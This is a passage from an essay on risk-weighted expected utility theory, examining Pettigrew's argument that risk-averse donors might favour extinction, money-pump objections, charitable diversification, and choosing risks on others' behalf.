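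The money pump argument also relies on two more controversial assumptions. The first is that what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. A resolute chooser denies this. The second is that a rational person who knows the whole set-up never pays for what she could have kept for free. Someone who thinks of herself as a series of selves can deny this, because the free plan was not available to any single self. The money pump therefore doesn't refute either of Buchak's positions without further argument.

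Gustafsson offers several objections to resolute choice. If Rhoda sticks to a plan while preferring to abandon it, she acts against preferences that already account for everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, that suggests that the original ones were flawed. If it makes her unable to deviate, she has bound herself in advance, which is an extra option that the original problem did not include. She might value keeping to plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks this is like caring about sunk costs. A defender of resolute choice can reply that Rhoda should follow her preference between whole plans, even if she later prefers to deviate. The two sides then disagree about whether a reason for adopting a plan is still a reason to follow it once the danger it guarded against has passed.

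### Learning about the four futures

Pettigrew does not answer these objections in either the August 2022 version of his paper or the published one. If a money pump shows that REU is irrational, P2 is false and his argument fails, whatever the probabilities. If Buchak's defence succeeds, the donor can be either sophisticated or resolute, and each option causes problems in Pettigrew's own model. He does not make the following calculation, but it uses his figures, with k = 1.5.

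Suppose someone could tell the donor whether humanity, if it survives, will have one of the two extreme futures. If the answer is no, survival guarantees the middling future, which is better than extinction, so she prefers the Happy Future Fund. If the answer is yes, the happy future is still a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so misery has a probability of about 1% given survival and a weight of about 1.5%. She again prefers the Happy Future Fund, by a wide margin. She therefore prefers the Quiet End Foundation before hearing the answer, even though she would prefer the Happy Future Fund after hearing either answer.

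This happens because the happy future, at the top of the ranking, is at first very unlikely and gets very little weight. Once the donor knows that the middling future won't happen, the happy one is by far the most likely result of survival and keeps nearly all its weight.

A sophisticated donor would therefore refuse to hear the answer. She would give up as much as about 17.7 million years of the happiest life, in every possible future, to avoid hearing it. A resolute donor would listen and give to the Quiet End Foundation anyway. On Pettigrew's numbers, the answer is no about 99,999 times in 100,000, and in those cases she would be making extinction more likely after learning that the long miserable future will not happen.

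These two results make P2 much less attractive in this case than in simpler ones, although nobody can give a donor this information and a defender of REU could accept both results. Preferring a certain gain to a coin toss for slightly more than twice as much seems sensible, but it is harder to see the sense in hastening extinction because of a danger that one knows to be absent.

Grouping futures, as Pettigrew's model does, also requires more care under REU. Briggs observes that an expected utility maximizer can replace any group of outcomes with its average, but an REU maximizer cannot. Buchak replies that an REU maximizer can still simplify, provided each group fills an unbroken stretch of the ranking from worst to best. If Pettigrew's catch-all middling future includes some futures that are moderately worse than extinction, they belong lower in the ranking, where a risk-averse donor would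 give them extra weight. That would help his case, though how much depends on their probabilities.

### Many gambles and one future

Resolute choice raises another difficulty, because someone who judges whole plans should presumably consider all the gambles in a lifetime together. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that REU then recommends roughly what EU does. For example, if a coin toss pays either 100 units of utility or nothing, Rhoda values a single toss at 25 units. If she judges a hundred independent tosses as one package, she values the package at about 47 units per toss. For a thousand tosses, the value rises to about 49.1 units per toss, so she should prefer them to a thousand certain gains of 49 units each.

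This may well lead a risk-averse donor to agree with EU about bednets, where good and bad luck in different places tend to cancel out. It doesn't do so for extinction, because a thousand donations to the Happy Future Fund all change the probabilities of the same future rather than producing a thousand independent futures whose results average out. In Pettigrew's model, making a small change in those probabilities somewhat larger doesn't alter the ranking. The other gambles in a donor's life are far too small to offset a future worth 10^19 or −10^19. The results could average out only if there were a great many other civilisations with fates independent of ours.

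Kowalczyk and Venkatesh rule that out in their two-planet case, where both civilisations turn out wonderfully or both terribly. Waiting came out worse than ending humanity now because, under R(x) = x², it lowers the wonderful outcome's weight more than the terrible one's. If humanity ends now, the terrible outcome, worth −100, has a weight of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and the wonderful one, worth 100, has a weight of 0.7² = 0.49. The total is −2. If humanity waits for an even chance of being able to empty the other planet too, the probabilities are 15% for terrible, 50% for nobody on either planet and 35% for wonderful. The weights fall to 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775 for terrible and 0.35² = 0.1225 for wonderful, and the total is −15.5.

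Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this is harder to excuse than refusing information, because waiting for a new ability carries no risk of being misled. But in calculating their figure for waiting, they assume that humanity would use the ability if it gained it. A plan to wait and then leave the other planet alone has an REU of −2, the same as ending humanity now, so this is another case of dynamic inconsistency. Resolute choosers could wait at no loss, but they would have to keep to their plan and let civilisation on the other planet go ahead, even though they could prevent it and thought the gamble worse than an empty planet.

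## Charitable giving and taking risks for other people

Even if REU is a sound theory of rational choice, Pettigrew needs P3, which lets donors bring their own attitudes to risk into moral decisions. Buchak examines such decisions in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). She asks whether someone who wants only to do the most good should divide a gift between charities, and whether they should prefer a small good that is nearly certain to a much larger one that is unlikely.

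### Dividing a gift

Buchak imagines a donor with $200 and two charities, A and B. Each $100 given to a charity adds 2 units of good if the charity turns out to be highly effective and 1 unit if it doesn't. Buchak leaves the probabilities open, but if each charity has an even chance of being highly effective, the gift has an EU of 3 however the donor divides it. If one charity is even slightly more promising, an EU maximiser should give it everything. They would have a reason to divide the money only if, for example, extra money did less and less good, or one charity diagnosed a disease and the other cured it.

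A risk-averse donor has a reason to divide the gift even without any such fact. With R(x) = x², giving $200 to one charity is worth 2 + 0.25 × 2, or 2.5. If the charities' prospects are independent, a divided gift has a 75% chance of producing at least 3 units and a 25% chance of producing 4, so it is worth 2 + 0.5625 + 0.0625, or 2.625. If exactly one charity will prove highly effective, as can happen when rival medical research programmes rely on opposing theories of what causes a disease, dividing guarantees 3. If the charities are bound to succeed or fail together, dividing makes no difference. In the independent case, dividing is better even when B is the weaker charity, as long as B's chance of being highly effective is above about 37%.

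These results assume that nothing else is uncertain, and Buchak describes three situations in which risk-averse donors might not split their donation. One charity may insure against an existing danger, for example by supplying vitamins that protect against a disease that may be present. Other donors may already be giving much more to A, so that giving everything to B hedges the donations as a whole. And if the background uncertainty is large enough, giving everything to the charity with the higher EU may offer at least as good a chance as splitting does of reaching every level of total good, and a better chance of reaching some. Decision theorists call this stochastic dominance, and REU maximisers respect it whatever their attitude to risk.

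### Unknown probabilities

Donors often don't know the probabilities either. Someone can dislike this ambiguity without being risk-averse, or be risk-averse without disliking ambiguity. Buchak models ambiguity with a set of probability functions. The donor works out an option's expected utility under each function, then takes a weighted average of the lowest and the highest. An ambiguity-averse donor gives the lowest more than half the weight.

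Suppose a donor gives three-quarters of the weight to the lowest possible expected utility (EU) and one-quarter to the highest, and knows only that charity A's chance of being highly effective is either 25% or 75%. Giving A the whole $200 has an EU of either 2.5 or 3.5, so the donor values it at 2.75. Suppose the same is true of charity B. If B's chance is high exactly when A's is low, perhaps because the two estimates come from opposing scientific models, a divided gift has an EU of 3 either way, and the donor prefers it. If both chances could be low together or high together, a divided gift is also worth 2.75, so the donor has no reason to divide the money.

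### A sure small good or an unlikely large one

Buchak's second question involves three kinds of programme. A "steady increase" programme, such as distributing bednets, is almost certain to do a small amount of good. "Existential insurance", such as work against pandemics or nuclear weapons, makes a massively bad event less likely. An "existential lottery" ticket, such as a project to colonise Mars, makes a massively good event more likely.

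In her example, the bad event has a utility of −100, the good event 100 and the neutral case 0. The insurance lowers the chance of the bad event by one percentage point, the lottery ticket raises the chance of the good event by one, and the steady programme adds just over 1 unit in the neutral case, so all three raise EU by 1. Beyond her example, the table assumes that the bad and good events each start with a probability of 5% and that the risk-averse donor has R(x) = x². The ambiguity-averse donor thinks the insurance or the lottery ticket might shift the probability by between zero and two points, and gives the lowest estimate three-quarters of the weight.

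| Programme | Gain in EU | Gain for a risk-averse donor | Gain for an ambiguity-averse donor | Gain for a donor who is both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Existential insurance | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Existential lottery | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

Buchak finds it surprising that risk aversion gives no reason to rank the steady programme first. If the three are equally good on average, risk-averse donors prefer the insurance and risk-inclined donors prefer the lottery ticket. Only an ambiguity-averse donor can rank the steady programme above both, and even that donor may prefer the insurance if they are also strongly risk-averse. As she says, real programmes are rarely equally good on average, so attitudes to risk and ambiguity raise or lower a programme's standing but don't determine its rank on their own.

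Her result supports longtermist work against extinction only if extinction is the worst thing that could happen, because otherwise that work doesn't count as insurance. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival has an EU of 20, but someone with R(x) = x² values it at −28 and would rather humanity died out. If the worse of the two futures is merely dull and worth 10, survival is better than extinction in either case, and everyone should want to protect it. Buchak and Pettigrew reach different conclusions from the same decision rule because only Pettigrew's model includes an outcome worse than the one being insured against.

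### Caring about the world and caring about one's own contribution

Many donors who avoid long shots worry that their own gift will achieve nothing. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) distinguish this worry from aversion to bad outcomes for the world. Their character Evie has $1,000 to donate and accepts that reducing the risk of extinction has the highest expected value. But the chance that her money would prevent extinction is perhaps one in a trillion trillion, so she prefers a global health charity. Risk aversion explains her preference only if she applies it to the difference she makes. Risk aversion about how good the world will be could favour either choice.

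They argue that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, and one of their examples involves a coin toss. The table shows the total good in the world, with the bonus in option B set to 10 where they use a variable.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 30 |

Option A adds 10 for certain, while option B is equally likely to add nothing or 30. Someone who applies R(x) = x² to the difference they make values B at 7.5 and so chooses A. But the world's total value is equally likely to be 10 or 20 under A, and 10 or 30 under B, so B stochastically dominates A.

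Groups of such donors can also defeat their own purpose. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does some minor harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. If both choose the risky project, exactly one of them will save four lives and the other will save none. Each chooses the safe project to be sure of making a difference, so together they still save four lives but also cause harm. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent, though not that they are immoral.

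This criticism partly applies to Buchak's case for dividing gifts, because she suggests that some people divide their gifts to make the most difference with their own money. It does not affect Pettigrew's argument, because his donor applies the risk function to the value of the whole future.

In a paper on whether risk-averse altruists should divide their gifts, Snowden (2015) argues that risk aversion is unjustified when someone's preferences are altruistic, so a donor making a single gift should choose one charity. This objection does apply to Pettigrew's argument. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) distinguishes choices for oneself from choices for others, and holds that people should maximise expected welfare when choosing for others. If he is right, P3 is false even if P2 is true. His view has some merit, because a donor's caution affects other people, whereas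 investors bear the consequences of their own caution. But people often think they should be more careful with others than with themselves, and Buchak bases a principle on that thought.

### Buchak's Risk Principle

Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks a person could reasonably choose either treatment for himself, but that you should choose ice for your acquaintance if you don't know how he feels about risk.

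Buchak's Risk Principle of 2017, which Pettigrew quotes, generalises this. Under it, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". The phrase "within reason" matters because Buchak distinguishes rational attitudes from reasonable ones. Extreme risk aversion may be rational, in that it is consistent, without being reasonable. Pettigrew compares such an attitude to Derek Parfit's example of someone indifferent to pain on Tuesdays.

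Buchak contrasts attitudes to risk with tastes. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla, that is a reason to buy chocolate for an acquaintance. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizeable minority would not, she thinks you should not take it on his behalf. Pettigrew agrees when the minority is sizeable, but points out that her principle would also forbid the risk if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the acquaintance would refuse it. Even if the acquaintance turned out to be that rare person, he could hardly fault you for following strong evidence.

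Pettigrew therefore replaces the cautious default with a rule that gives extra weight to risk-averse attitudes. He thinks someone choosing for another person should consider every attitude to risk that person might have and how likely each one is, then give the more risk-averse ones more weight than the evidence alone would. The same rule applies to groups, so a government may build nuclear power stations that some reasonable citizens think are too dangerous, provided it has given those citizens' attitudes extra weight. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone. For example, if you know that Budapest would be a very good holiday and that Bucharest would be either good or wonderful, you may choose Bucharest for yourself and a risk-averse friend.

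### The argument addressed to everyone

In the August 2022 version, Pettigrew supports the extra weight with a case about eight hikers roped together on a mountain. Their leader must decide whether to climb a section where a fall would badly injure them all, and she has no time to ask them. She knows that they agree on the probabilities and on how good or bad each result would be, but that five would take the risk and three would not. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

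In the published version, Pettigrew replaces the hikers with an indoor event during the COVID-19 pandemic. A risk-neutral organiser can pay for air filters or for better food. The food has the higher EU, but most of the guests are risk-averse enough to prefer the filters, and Pettigrew thinks the organiser should buy them. This case gives less support to his principle, because the cautious guests are a majority and the organiser could buy the filters without giving anyone's preferences extra weight.

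Pettigrew's second argument keeps P1 and P2 but changes P3 so that donors use the combined risk attitudes of everyone their choice might affect. Most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. The combined attitude may therefore be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation. If it is, even a risk-neutral or risk-inclined donor morally ought to give to the foundation. Pettigrew calls this plausible but not definitive.

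The result depends heavily on how the donor combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew leaves the method open but suggests taking a weighted average of their risk functions, with larger weights for the more risk-averse. He does not apply this to his model of the four futures, where it creates a problem for his argument. Averaging the risk functions gives the same result as averaging each person's REU. At k = 1.5, a donation to the Happy Future Fund loses about 8.9 million units, but for a risk-neutral person it gains about 1,001 million. Risk-neutral people therefore need only about 0.9% of the total weight for the average to favour the donation. If a tenth of the population were risk-neutral and everyone else had a k of 1.5, each risk-averse person would have to count for more than twelve times as much as each risk-neutral person to prevent this. Giving everyone else a k of 2 raises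 the threshold only to about 1.8%.

The evidence that most people are risk-averse also provides little information about how they weigh tiny probabilities. Buchak notes that many people have an S-shaped risk profile, which makes them risk-inclined about small chances of something very good. Suppose such a person gives any tiny probability p, whether of the best or the worst outcome, a weight of p^0.6. On Pettigrew's figures, the long happy future gets a weight of 1 in 1,000 and the long miserable one about 1 in 16,000, so this person should give to the Happy Future Fund.

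### Consent and interests

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that donors should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They see little reason for someone who wants to serve another person's interests to follow that person's judgment about which risks to take, except when acting as a legal proxy or an elected representative.

If people's attitudes do reflect their interests, another problem arises. Suppose a policy gives one person a small benefit for certain and another a 1% chance of a large benefit. Under an alternative policy, the first person has a 98% chance of the small benefit, a 1% chance of the large one and a 1% chance of nothing. The second has a 2% chance of the small benefit. Two people with Allais preferences could both prefer the first policy. But their chances can be correlated so that, under either policy, there is a 1% chance that one person gets the large benefit and the other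 the small one, and a 99% chance that one gets the small benefit and the other nothing. Someone who doesn't care who gets what should then be indifferent between the policies. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that preferences about risk probably do not show what is in a person's interest, although they accept that one could give up this impartiality instead.

They instead explain the hikers by a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. This duty also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk, and why you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash. Pettigrew can allow the ticket only because he has restricted his principle to harms, a restriction already built into their duty. They argue that the duty fits common intuitions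 better than extra weight for the risk-averse, though they do not insist that it exists. The duty would not obviously help the Quiet End Foundation, since few people would consent to what the foundation does.

### People whose attitudes depend on the choice

Decisions about extinction also affect who will exist, and therefore whose attitudes to risk there will be to respect. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give the example of someone who can have a child in their twenties or a different child in their thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up to be risk-averse. The later child would certainly have a satisfied life, and would grow up to be risk-seeking. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other one.

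One remedy is to judge each option by the attitudes that people would have if that option were chosen. Another of their cases counts against this. A child will have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever the parents live, but would grow up risk-averse in a quiet suburb and risk-seeking in the city. The suburb is slightly more pleasant. Suppose the two possible lives are worth 100 and −100 in the city, and one unit more each in the suburb. A suburban child with R(x) = x² values the gamble at −49, while a city child with R(x) = √x values it at about 41. Under the remedy, the parents should therefore move to the city, even though the child's life will be slightly worse there whatever happens.

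Pettigrew anticipates part of this difficulty. He says that if you would refuse a risk on behalf of each possible population, you should also refuse it when you don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that the possible populations are unlikely to agree. Even if all of them were risk-averse, the same puzzles would arise if some were more risk-averse than others.

### Overturning unanimous preferences

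Someone who tries to respect several people's attitudes to risk must also choose whether to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then adjust for risk, or to work out what each person's prospects are worth to that person and then add up those values. In Pettigrew's example of why the order matters, Ann is risk-neutral, Bob has the risk function R(x) = x^1.4, and a fair coin decides what each of them gets.

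| | Heads | Tails | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A: Ann | 12 | −8 | 2 |
| Option A: Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option A: total | 12 | −8 | |
| Option B: Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option B: Bob | 12 | −8 | −0.42 |
| Option B: total | 13 | −7 | |

Both people affected prefer A, but B produces more total welfare however the coin lands. Pettigrew's method adds up welfare first, so it selects B against their wishes. He replies that any plausible decision rule that ranks outcomes by total welfare would do the same, including the longtermist's own rule of maximising expected value.

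That is a good defence of his first argument, which doesn't depend on following other people's attitudes. It works less well for the second, in which the donor is supposed to defer to those attitudes but ends up overriding what Ann and Bob both want. Valuing each person's prospects first and then adding the values would respect their wishes, since A is worth 2 in total and B only 0.58, but the donor would then choose the option that is certain to produce less welfare.

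Buchak faces a similar difficulty in an argument that derives principles for distributing goods from what risk-averse people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that this leads to choices that violate unanimous preferences and choices that guarantee worse distributions. In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026) argues that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens among people, and uses this connection to develop a general form for principles that cover both known and unknown attitudes to risk.

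Starting with each person's prospects is especially hard in the case of extinction. In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future and the long miserable one contain different people. Someone who would exist only in the miserable future faces no gamble between happiness and misery, because the only life they could have is a miserable one. They have good reason to object to that life, but their objection does not depend on their attitude to risk.
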